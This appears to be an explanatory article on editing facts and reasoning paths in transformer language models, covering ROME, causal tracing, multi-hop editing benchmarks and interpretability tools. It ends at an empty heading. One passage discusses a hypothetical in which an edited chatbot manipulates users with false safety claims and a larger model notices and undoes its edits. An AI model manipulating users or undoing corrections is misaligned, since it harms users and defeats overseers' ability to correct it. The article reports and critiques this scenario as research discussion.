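# Editing reasoning paths in transformers: changing chains of computation instead of single facts

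## Why editing single facts was not enough

Model editing techniques change how a trained neural network behaves on one chosen matter without retraining it. Most of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, and most of it has dealt with single facts. For example, changing a small share of the numbers inside a model can make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". Researchers hope to use such edits to keep models up to date, remove private information and correct false statements.

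A newer line of work tries to edit the reasoning path, the sequence of intermediate results and operations that takes a model from a question to an answer. To answer what language the founder of Amazon grew up speaking, for example, a model has to get from the company to its founder and then from the founder to a language. Editing the single fact about the founder's language may not change that answer. The reason depends on how a language model computes its next word and on what the best-known editing method changes.

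### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019 and that served for many of the experiments below, the list has 1,600 entries. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it, and researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. If h stands for that total, then for layer l

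h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) comes from the layer's attention heads and m(l) from its MLP.

Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

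The matrices are weights, which training sets and which stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the vectors the model computes while processing a particular prompt. A change to the weights therefore affects every later prompt, while a change to an activation affects only one run. Fact editors mostly work on weights. Researchers studying what a component does mostly work on activations, because they can swap one and see how the output changes.

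### How ROME overwrites a fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) set the pattern for editing single facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in downtown, Seattle). They test for the fact by giving the model text that expresses the subject and relation, then checking whether it predicts the object.

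To find where the model retrieves such a fact, they ran the model three times on the same prompt, a procedure they call causal tracing. In the clean run, they recorded every activation. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model usually failed to give the right answer. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored one recorded activation, at one layer and one token position, then let the model finish its computation. The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. MLPs mattered far more than attention at that token, because restoring an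 MLP output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring an attention output recovered only 1.6.

From this Meng and colleagues inferred a mechanism. MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector that stands for the subject and put out a vector that carries facts about it, and attention in later layers copies the information to the end of the prompt. (Tracing turned out to be a poor guide to the best place to edit, according to evidence that *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reviews.)

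On this picture the MLP's second matrix, W, works like a lookup table. The vector that arrives at it is a key, and the vector it returns is a value. To edit a fact, one needs the key k that the subject produces and a value v that will lead the rest of the model to the new object. Meng and colleagues get k by running the subject's name through the model behind various short random texts and averaging the vectors that arrive at the matrix. They find v by gradient descent, searching for the output vector that makes the new object most probable. A second term in the search holds the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower stays a tower. Then they change the matrix:

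W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator v − Wk is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix currently returns. C is a covariance matrix of the layer's keys on ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. Its inverse shifts the update away from directions common in those keys. The update has rank one because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector.

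A small example shows how an edit affects other keys. Let W and C both be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, so that W returns every key unchanged. The editor wants the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1). The update adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which gives a new matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1). The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key and still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so its output unintentionally shifts by 0.6 of the gap, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

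Real keys have thousands of entries, so they can interfere with one another much less, and ROME's first results were strong. Meng and colleagues built a dataset of false statements, CounterFact, and inserted 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new object became more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old object, the old object was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before editing. *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor method, MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can insert up to 10,000 facts at once.

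### Edits tied to a name

The project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* promised more than repetition: after an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model would apply the new fact "in very different linguistic contexts". In 2022 Jacques Thibodeau, an alignment researcher, tried out how different the contexts could be, mostly on GPT-2, and published the results on the forum LessWrong as *But is it really in Rome?*

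An edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome worked when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When asked how to get there, the model gave directions past the Colosseum. The edit failed when the prompt named the city and the model had to supply the tower. The edited model completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", and the same sentence about Paris with "Eiffel Tower". Thibodeau got this result every time the subject and object changed places. Meng and colleagues had listed this limitation themselves, because a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reverse statement, and changing both takes two edits.

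The tests most relevant to reasoning replaced the subject's name with a description. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. Thibodeau then asked for the mother tongue of the lead actress of *The Earrings of Madame de…*, a film in which Darrieux starred, and the model answered French, as it had before the edit. Another edit changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French. The model answered French when the prompt named him, and invented a childhood in France or Quebec, but it answered Spanish when the prompt said "the founder of Amazon" instead. The Amazon test is weaker evidence than the Darrieux test because Thibodeau gave no answer to that prompt from before the edit, and GPT-2 may never have connected the description with Bezos. The Darrieux prompt was tested both before and after the edit, though French is also a reasonable guess for the star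 of a film with a French subject.

Both failures make sense given how ROME works. It attaches the new value to a key made from the tokens of a name. A description of the same subject ends in different tokens, so it produces a different key. If that key overlaps little with the edited one, the matrix returns roughly what it did before the edit.

Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, measured the same dependence on wording over a larger set of edits. They used ROME and other methods to change moral judgments in GPT-2 XL, for example to make it complete "Keeping promises demonstrates" with "self-rigidity" instead of "reliability". Across 1,200 edits, ROME scored 1.0 on the edited sentence and 0.79 when they reworded the verb, but only 0.27 when they reworded the action ("committing academic dishonesty" for "cheating"). They attribute this drop to the key, which ROME builds from the words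 of the action. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small low-rank matrix to each chosen weight matrix, scored 0.86 on the same reworded actions. GPT-2 XL can therefore apply a new judgment to another phrasing, and much of ROME's failure comes from its single key. A rewording is still an easier test than a description, because it does not require the model to use a second fact.

The edits also affect more than they should, as the key (0.6, 0.8) showed in the small case. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to move the Louvre to Rome in a smaller GPT-2 model. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The standard test had missed this because its prompts about neighbouring subjects never mention the edited one. When Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the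 edited statement in front of each of those prompts, the share of neighbouring facts that GPT-2 XL got right after a ROME edit dropped from 0.76 to 0.14. The unedited model's share also dropped, from 0.78 to 0.52, so the added sentence alone accounts for less than half of the fall. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023), which used a different measure, reports that ROME changes facts about related entities about 21% of the time.

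Thibodeau saw both problems after editing the statement that cheese comes from cow's milk. The French word "fromage" kept the old association even though it means cheese, while "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda" sometimes took on the new one. This is roughly what one would expect if the edit spreads according to how close the words' vectors are rather than what the words mean.

The old fact also remains in the model after an edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a single learned mask that prunes parts of an edited GPT-2 XL and restores the original answer for roughly 75% to 90% of ROME edits, depending on the type of relation. The edit had blocked a route to the old answer without removing the information needed to produce it.

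A reader's comment under Thibodeau's post pointed out that a request to change one fact leaves related facts unsettled. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, where in Rome does it stand, and what happened to the building that stood there? If a person's mother tongue is now French, did the parents live in France, and how did they get there? A better algorithm would not remove this difficulty, because somebody still has to decide how far the change should go.

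### Proposals to edit more than facts

Thibodeau had come to ROME with a larger hope, based on John Wentworth's proposal for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth supposed that an advanced AI would contain a general search process, a part that looks for ways to reach a given goal, and that the AI's internal concepts would roughly match human ones. If both were true, developers with good enough tools for reading the network could find the search process and the concept they wanted the system to aim at, then rewire the search process to aim at that concept. Wentworth called this retargeting the search. It is an early proposal to edit how a model reaches its answers rather than what it has stored.

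Wentworth offered the proposal as a baseline for thinking, without testing it, and acknowledged that either assumption could fail and that somebody would still have to choose the right target. A commenter questioned the assumption about the search process, using the chess program Stockfish as an example. Stockfish searches through moves, but its speed comes from rules of thumb that only help with winning. If its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible, those rules would be useless, as would its tables of solved endgames. If language models are like that, an editor could not change the goal in a single place, because know-how specific to the old goal would be spread throughout the network. Wentworth replied to a similar objection that many rules of thumb depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide whichever two points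 one wants to connect. A later critique, *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, questions the other assumption, arguing that the concepts may exist inside the system and still be too fuzzy to point at.

In a comment in *All of jacquesthibs's Comments + Replies* (jacquesthibs is his forum name), Thibodeau asked whether something like causal tracing could find the parts of a model that most affect its search, as causal tracing had found the parts that most affect its recall of a fact. After testing ROME, he judged existing editing techniques "much too finicky" for the purpose.

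In 2023, *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* extended MEMIT from encyclopedic facts to common-sense statements. In September of that year, Ripa (2023) argued in *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* that widening the range of facts would never be enough. Ripa imagines a company that wants its chatbot to stop telling people where to find poisonous mushrooms. The company compiles every fact that links such mushrooms to habitats, places and Latin names, and overwrites each one with a random object of the same type. Ripa holds that even if all the edits succeed, the danger remains, because removing the facts does not remove the goal. A manipulative model could exaggerate how safe foraging is, or tell a user who distrusts the government that the authorities have already eradicated poisonous mushrooms. A user could also restore the missing information by pasting a document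 about mushrooms into the conversation.

Ripa says the whole scenario is fictional, and Ripa ran no experiment. The argument also shifts from one kind of model to another. It starts with a chatbot that answers questions, which has little to give away once the facts are gone, until somebody supplies them. The exaggerations and conspiracy theories require a model whose goal is to get people poisoned, and Ripa assumes that goal without giving evidence for it. The suggestion that a larger model might notice the edits and try to undo them is also a guess. There is better evidence for relearning from the prompt. Ripa cites an experiment by Onoe and colleagues in which putting a definition in front of the prompt did about as well as the editing methods of the day. The first multi-step benchmarks also supported the claim that edited facts fail to carry over to their implications.

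A model's behaviour depends on both the information it has and what it does with that information, but fact editing had changed only the information. Ripa therefore called for methods that edit decisions, skills and eventually goals. He suggested starting with the rules of a programming language, the instructions in a recipe, the neurons that other researchers had tied to particular tasks, and decisions that a model reaches through written reasoning, but he gave no method for editing any of these. The moral edits that Ripa later tested with Davies still used the fact-editing format, with an action as the subject and a judgment as the object. They changed which word follows a phrase, but the experiment did not test whether the model would then weigh a promise differently when making a decision.

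### What a reasoning edit could change

In *Reforming the Mechanism*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) explicitly proposed and named the task of reasoning editing. They asked whether changing a model's parameters could correct flawed reasoning, as others had done with flawed knowledge. They meant something fairly specific by the term, and other researchers who want to edit how a model reasons mean something else. There are at least three different targets.

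The question about the actress takes two steps, or hops, first from the film to Darrieux and then from Darrieux to a language. Darrieux is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate result that the first hop produces and the second uses. For the edited model to answer "English", the second hop must use the new fact even when Darrieux's name comes from the first hop and not from the prompt. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) concludes from experiments on attention heads that an edit must change both the fact and the pathways that carry it into later steps.

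There is direct evidence that changing one link in a chain can redirect what follows. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports an experiment with ten-hop chains on a transformer that runs the same layers several times. The experimenters took the activation that represented an intermediate entity in one chain and put it into another chain whose remaining steps were the same. The later results followed the transplanted entity. This intervention changed activations for a single run in a model of unusual design, so it leaves open whether an editor can get the same effect from a lasting change to the weights of an ordinary model.

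Lei and colleagues wanted to edit reasoning patterns, which are forms of inference shared by many questions with different content. In their medical example, a model correctly states that a brain aneurysm will show up on a scan as bleeding or swelling, but concludes from the absence of bleeding that there is no aneurysm. The inference is wrong because there might be swelling. A fact editor could insert the right conclusion about aneurysms, but the model would still make the same mistake about engines or contracts. Lei and colleagues define a pattern as a template of premises and a goal, with placeholders for the particular statements. Two problems share a pattern if they fill the same template with different statements. A successful edit corrects the inference for every substitution and leaves other patterns alone, including some that look very much like the faulty one. For example, "not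 A" does follow from "if A then B" and "not B", so an edit that made the model less likely to make that inference would also do harm.

The remaining target is the course of written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought, and each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. An editor might want to change which step the model takes at a given point, or whether it stops to check a result. Ripa had suggested written reasoning as a starting point for editing decisions. Thibodeau had used causal tracing to see which tokens and layers an answer depended on, in a prompt that gave a question and some relevant facts and asked for a true-or-false answer, but did not develop the idea further.

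Written steps also change which answers an ordinary fact edit can affect. Asked to complete "The famous tower in Paris is called the", Thibodeau's edited model once produced "Eiffel Tower. It's in Rome." The prompt did not contain the edited name, so the edit could not take effect until the model wrote the name itself. Similarly, a model puts the edited name into its own context if it writes that Jeff Bezos founded Amazon before it names the language, but not if it answers directly.

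## Stating the change and the tests it must pass

Before editing a model, an editor has to decide which of its answers should change. Suppose an editor wants a model to treat Eddie Mathews, an American baseball player who was born in Texas and spent most of his career with the Braves, as a citizen of the United Kingdom. The request can be written briefly as replacing the triple (Eddie Mathews, citizen of, United States) with (Eddie Mathews, citizen of, United Kingdom), but its consequences take more work to write down.

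| | Question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must change | Of which country is Mathews a citizen? | United States | United Kingdom |
| Must change | What is the capital of the country of which Mathews is a citizen? | Washington, D.C. | London |
| Must stay | What is the capital of the United States? | Washington, D.C. | Washington, D.C. |
| Must stay | Of which country is his teammate Hank Aaron a citizen? | United States | United States |
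| Left open | Where was Mathews born? | Texas | Texas, or somewhere in Britain |
| Left open | What was his career? | Baseball | Baseball, or something else |

Answering the question about the capital of Mathews's country requires a reasoning path from Mathews to the United Kingdom, the bridge entity, and then to London. An editor who forces the answer "London" by changing the capital of the United States makes the model give the wrong capital for that country.

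### What the request leaves open

The request is consistent with two different histories. If Mathews had been British from birth, he probably would not have been born in Texas, and he might have grown up playing cricket. If he had moved to London after he retired, his birthplace and career would be unchanged.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, trace this difficulty to belief revision, the branch of philosophy that studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs on learning something new. In their example, an agent learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, but can't tell from this whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but in many cases nobody can say which world that is.

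Part of the trouble is missing context. People usually learn a fact from some source, as part of a conversation, whereas an editing method gets only a prompt and a new answer. One more sentence, such as "Mathews gave up his American citenship for a British one after he retired", would settle both open rows and rule out dual citizenship, which the new triple alone leaves possible. Hase and colleagues found a similar gap in CounterFact, the dataset used to test ROME. For the prompt about Tom Hanks's profession, it lists only "actor" as correct, but they found 13 professions in a web search.

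They propose grading edited models against probabilities. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from Wikidata, a public database of facts stored as triples, and built in dependencies between properties. For example, a person's birthplace makes some citizenships more likely than others. A Bayesian model counts how often properties occur together in the corpus and calculates the correct probability of each answer before and after an edit. Suppose the edit changes a person's birthplace and the question is whether they hold a particular citizenship. For each possible birthplace, the Bayesian model multiplies the probability that the person was born there by the share of people born there who hold that citizenship, then adds the results. If an edit makes it 95% likely that Mathews was born in London and 5% likely that he was born in Texas, and 90% of people born in London and 1% of people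 born in Texas are British citizens, the probability that he is British is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 86%.

Hase and colleagues trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on the corpus and edited it with LoRA. For edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the edited model always gave the new fact, but its accuracy on the dependent questions fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after it. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better. The exact probabilities are also known only because they chose the dependencies themselves, and nobody has such a table for the real world. Mathews's case is harder because the inference runs backwards, from citizenship to birthplace. A British birthplace becomes more likely, but by how much depends on the probability the model already assigns to his being born in Texas.

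Other researchers use rules to settle open cases. *EchoEdit*, by Shi, Huang and colleagues, has a language model write rules for how far each edit should spread. In its worked example, changing Obama's birthplace from Kenya to Hawaii also changes his citizenship from Kenyan to American. Birthplace does not determine citizenship, so the rule assumes the link. The grader then has to accept such assumptions. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) instructs the language model that grades answers not to dispute the reference answers on the basis of real-world knowledge.

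Pinter and Elhadad, in an earlier critique that Hase and colleagues discuss, concluded that people should not treat language models as editable stores of facts. Hase and colleagues disagree and want a better definition of the task. Their objections matter most for the open rows of the table. They matter less for the capital of Mathews's country, because "London" follows from the new fact and an unchanged one. A model that still answers "Washington, D.C." has failed on any reasonable reading of the request.

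The Mathews edit, like most test edits, replaces a truth with a falsehood. Hase and colleagues cite earlier evidence that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's mistakes, so success on such edits may overstate how well a method would repair real errors.

### Success, generality and locality

*CoME* (2025) gives typical definitions of the tests for editing a single fact. Edit success, which many papers call efficacy, is the share of edits after which the model answers the edit prompt with the new object. Generality is the share of reworded prompts that the model also answers with the new object. Locality is the share of prompts about unedited facts that the model answers as it did before the edit.

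Generality in this narrow sense covers only Mathews's citizenship, however the question is worded. In tests of reasoning, it covers every answer that should change, including the capital. Papers differ even more in how they measure locality. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, counts how many facts the model knew before the edit and still gets right after it. Some are unrelated to the edit, while others are neighbours that share the edited relation, as Hank Aaron's citizenship would be here. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* instead reports how much an edit changes the model's scores on two general question sets, MMLU and CSQA.

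The choice of test can determine whether a method looks safe. CaKE, which fine-tunes a model on practice questions about the new fact, changed both general scores by less than half a percent in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*. In Shi's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, CaKE preserved only 39% of the neighbouring facts. The experiments differ in other ways too, but a general exam has few questions about the citizenship of particular people, so this kind of damage could hardly affect its score.

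For a reasoning pattern, the model has to answer "true" if the goal follows from the premises, "false" if its negation follows, and "N/A" if neither does. Lei and colleagues count an edit as successful if the model gives the desired answer on every example in the editing set. To measure generality, they edit the model on one instance of a pattern and compute its accuracy on the pattern's other instances. They repeat this for each instance and average the results. To measure locality, they average the same edited models' accuracy on instances of all the other patterns.

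All instances of a pattern have the same correct answer, which makes generality easy to achieve by accident. In the aneurysm example, the absence of bleeding doesn't settle the question, so the correct answer is "N/A". A model that answered "N/A" to everything would have perfect generality on that pattern, and only the locality score would reveal the problem.

Lei and colleagues' formal definition of locality is also stricter than the score they compute, because it requires every previously correct answer to stay the same. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions about other patterns correctly, and an edit makes ten of those answers wrong and corrects ten others. The measured locality is 0.70, the same as if the edit had changed no answers. Detecting the ten new errors requires comparing the answers before and after the edit, question by question.

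### Three benchmarks for edited facts

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests edits with chains of two to four facts from Wikidata. In each chain, one or more facts are replaced so that the final answer changes. A smaller part of the dataset uses real changes instead. For example, when Rishi Sunak became the British prime minister, the answer to who is married to the prime minister changed. Each chain comes with three phrasings of the full question, and multi-hop accuracy is the share of chains for which the model answers at least one phrasing correctly. Two other scores check whether the model can state each edited fact and whether it can state every fact in the chain. They help distinguish a missing fact from a failure to combine facts. Many recent papers use a subset of 3,000 cases that the maintainers corrected in September 2024 because some of the original edits conflicted.

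MQuAKE's headline score concerns answers that should change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, also test what should stay. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 2,000 edits based on facts that had recently entered Wikidata, 1,000 that give a random fact a false object, and 1,000 that do the same for well-known subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions, which fall under six criteria. Applied to Mathews, they look like this:

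| Criterion | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Respect rules that link relations. If an edit gave Mathews a new brother, that brother's siblings should include Mathews. |
| Compositionality I | Name London as the capital of Mathews's country |
| Compositionality II | Name the United Kingdom as the country of the batter on the first cover of *Sports Illustrated*, who was Mathews |
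| Subject aliasing | Give the new citizenship for "Edwin Lee Mathews" too |
| Preservation | Keep the United States as well, if the request only added a second citizenship |
| Relation specificity | Leave his date of birth alone |

To generate the questions, Cohen and colleagues took 54 relations and, for each one, listed by hand the others that depend on it. A rule supplies the new value of each relation on the list, and every other relation must keep its old value. The scheme can't leave a case undecided, so Mathews's birthplace would have to count either as something the edit changes or as something it must leave alone. Cohen and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

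To keep the tests fair, Cohen and colleagues also scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model had already known the necessary facts. For example, they did not score a question about the capital of Mathews's new country, the United Kingdom, if the model had not known that capital. Even so, ROME answered only about 38% of each kind of compositional question correctly on GPT-2 XL. The tests are passable, however. Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA, this beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points across the whole benchmark.

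*Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReCoE, which tests six ways of using a fact besides following a chain: superlatives, comparison, sorting, counting, aggregation and subtraction. It combines existing question sets with questions written by a language model. Each item has a question, its answer and the supporting facts, together with a set of false facts and the answer that would follow from them. The tester inserts the false facts and checks whether the model switches to the second answer. A counting question in this style might ask how many of Mathews, Aaron and their teammate Warren Spahn are American citizens. After the edit, the answer should drop from three to two.

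All the editing methods that Hua and colleagues tested did badly on ReCoE. The models' written reasoning may help explain why: the models could state the edited facts when asked directly but often failed to recall them while working through a problem.

### Why a multi-hop score can mislead

The two compositional criteria in RippleEdits both test two-hop reasoning, but only one requires an answer that is not part of the edit. To name the capital of Mathews's country, the model has to get from Mathews to "United Kingdom" and then to "London". To name the country of the batter on the magazine cover, it has to identify the batter as Mathews and then produce "United Kingdom", which the edit trained it to produce. A model that has only become more likely to say "United Kingdom" therefore has a good chance of passing the second test.

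Shi, who draws this distinction to motivate an editing method called LEGIBLE, counted both kinds in a test set of 300 two-hop questions from MQuAKE. The newly written object was the answer in 241 of them and purely a bridge in only 59. A method that answered all 241 and none of the 59 would score 80% on multi-hop accuracy without reasoning from a new fact. Shi therefore also reports bridge accuracy, the share of correct answers on questions where an edited hop leads into an unedited one.

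The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning reached 71% multi-hop accuracy but 30% bridge accuracy on a separate set of 213 bridge questions. After an edit that made the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, the fine-tuned model answered "Latvia" when asked for the official language of her country. AlphaEdit, a successor of ROME that also ties its edits to the subject's name, had 19% multi-hop accuracy and 53% bridge accuracy. AlphaEdit does better when the question names the edited subject, as bridge questions usually do, and almost always fails when the model has to infer the subject.

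*SUIT* (2025) reports the same weakness on 100 RippleEdits cases, where AlphaEdit scored 48% on Compositionality I and zero on Compositionality II. Averaging the two categories would hide this weakness, but *ChainEdit* (2025) and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) both merge them into a single reasoning score.

Bridge accuracy needs a baseline because models often fail to combine even unedited facts. Before any edit, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 54% of the original versions of the 213 chains. Shi also reports composition retention, which is bridge accuracy on only the chains the model could complete before the edit. Fine-tuning scored 37% on this measure.

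Scores also depend on the marking rules. Shi's main score counts an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the short output, for either of two phrasings of the question. A stricter rule requires the name in the first clause and rejects any output that also contains the bridge or the old answer. Under this rule, the score dropped from 54% to 35% for the unedited model and from 30% to 15% for fine-tuning.

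## Following intermediate results through the layers

If an edited model gives the wrong capital for Mathews's country, researchers can't tell from the answer alone which step failed. The model may not have identified the country as the United Kingdom, or it may have done so and then failed to look up the capital. To find out, researchers examine the activations between the question and the answer. They can replace an activation and measure the effect on the output, or translate an activation into words.

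### Replacing an activation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The causal tracing that Meng and colleagues used to develop ROME is an early version, which spoils one of the runs with random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend using two real prompts instead. The basic procedure has five steps:

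1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position.
4. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every layer and position of interest.

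The choice of prompts determines which parts of the model the experiment can find. Swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum reveals the parts that process the landmark, and swapping the English prompt for an Italian one reveals those that register the language. Components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as those that register that the answer should be a place, do not show up.

The direction of the copying also matters. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, "denoising" copies an activation from a successful run into a failing one, which tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. "Noising" copies in the other direction, which tests whether the model needs the original activation. If an answer requires two components, spoiling either one ruins it, so noising finds both. Denoising finds neither, because restoring one component leaves the other wrong. If either component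 is enough by itself, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. In real models, some attention heads take over when another head fails, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up for about 70% of the loss. A component that seems unnecessary may therefore have a backup.

If patching a layer restores the answer, that does not prove the layer computed it, because an activation from layer 20, for example, already includes the results of the layers before it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the effect could also lead to different conclusions.

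### Translating an activation into words

The simplest translation tool is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. After its last layer, a transformer multiplies the final vector by a matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same operation to a vector h from an earlier layer:

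p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before this step. If "London" gets a high probability halfway through the layers, the model has probably computed the answer by then.

The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that the middle layers represent information the same way the last one does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found it unreliable. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, for example, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens addresses this by learning a separate translation for each layer. Both lenses give probabilities for single tokens, which makes the Mathews edit harder to follow because the names of the old and new countries both begin with "United".

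Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, have the model describe its own activations. To identify an entity, they use a prompt that lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x". They replace the vector for "x" with the activation they want to inspect and let the model continue. If it writes "United Kingdom" and a description of the country, the activation contained enough information to identify it. The method also works in early layers. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions from successive layers went from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander.

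Only the patched vector carries information from the original question into the new prompt, but the layers after the patch can add other knowledge. A Patchscopes result therefore shows that the model can derive an entity from the vector, not that the vector already represents it. Neither Patchscopes nor the lenses can show whether the model used the information in the original run. To test that, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

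### The two-hop route

The standard account of latent two-hop reasoning comes from two 2024 papers. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA 2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase about the singer and checked whether "Stevie" had a higher probability than when the prompt named another song, such as "Thriller". At the best layer, it did for 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% by chance.

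For the second hop, Yang and colleagues nudged the same vector in the direction that made "Stevie" more probable. Then they checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so greater size helped only the first hop. Results varied widely with the type of question. Even in the 70-billion-parameter model, they found strong evidence of both hops for at most 12 of the 52 types. They expected that models also use other routes.

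Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, worked out where and when the steps happen. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which leads through John Lennon to Yoko Ono. To exclude guesses, they removed queries that a model could still answer without the song title or without the word "performer". In the six models they studied, they found three stages:

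- In the early layers, the vector at the end of the description ("the performer of Imagine") comes to represent the bridge entity, Lennon.
- In the middle layers, attention carries information about Lennon to the last token of the prompt.
- In later layers, the model applies the second relation there and gets Ono.

In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, Patchscopes first detected the bridge entity at about layer 9, at the end of the description, and the answer at about layer 13 or 14, at the last token. The order was the same in LLaMA 3 70B. To test the middle stage, Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the description to the last token, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. By combining this test with the translation tools, they detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered queries.

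The evidence that Lennon forms early is stronger than the evidence that the model transfers "Lennon" itself to the end of the prompt. In three of the six models, including the largest, the answer became readable at the last token slightly before the bridge did, on average. These averages cover different sets of queries, so this order does not refute the account.

### Swapping the entity or the relation

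In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested the account with interventions. They started from the same collection, which they count as 82,021 two-hop queries, but analyzed only 3,277 queries for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 768 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

One of their prompts concerns the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. In entity patching, they replaced the representation of France at the last token with that of China. If the later layers use that representation, the answer should change to the renminbi. Entity patches produced the expected answer in 85% of cases in Llama and 97% in Qwen. In relation patching, they kept France but replaced the representation of "official currency" with that of "capital", so the answer should change to Paris. Relation patches produced the expected answer in 56% of cases in Llama and 55% in Qwen.

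Entity patching changes a value, so the model still looks up a currency, but for a different country. Relation patching changes the operation the model performs on the same country, which makes it the closest of these experiments to editing the reasoning path itself. Like any activation change, it lasts for only one run. Its lower success rate may mean that a relation is harder to isolate in a single vector than an entity is.

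### Where the route breaks

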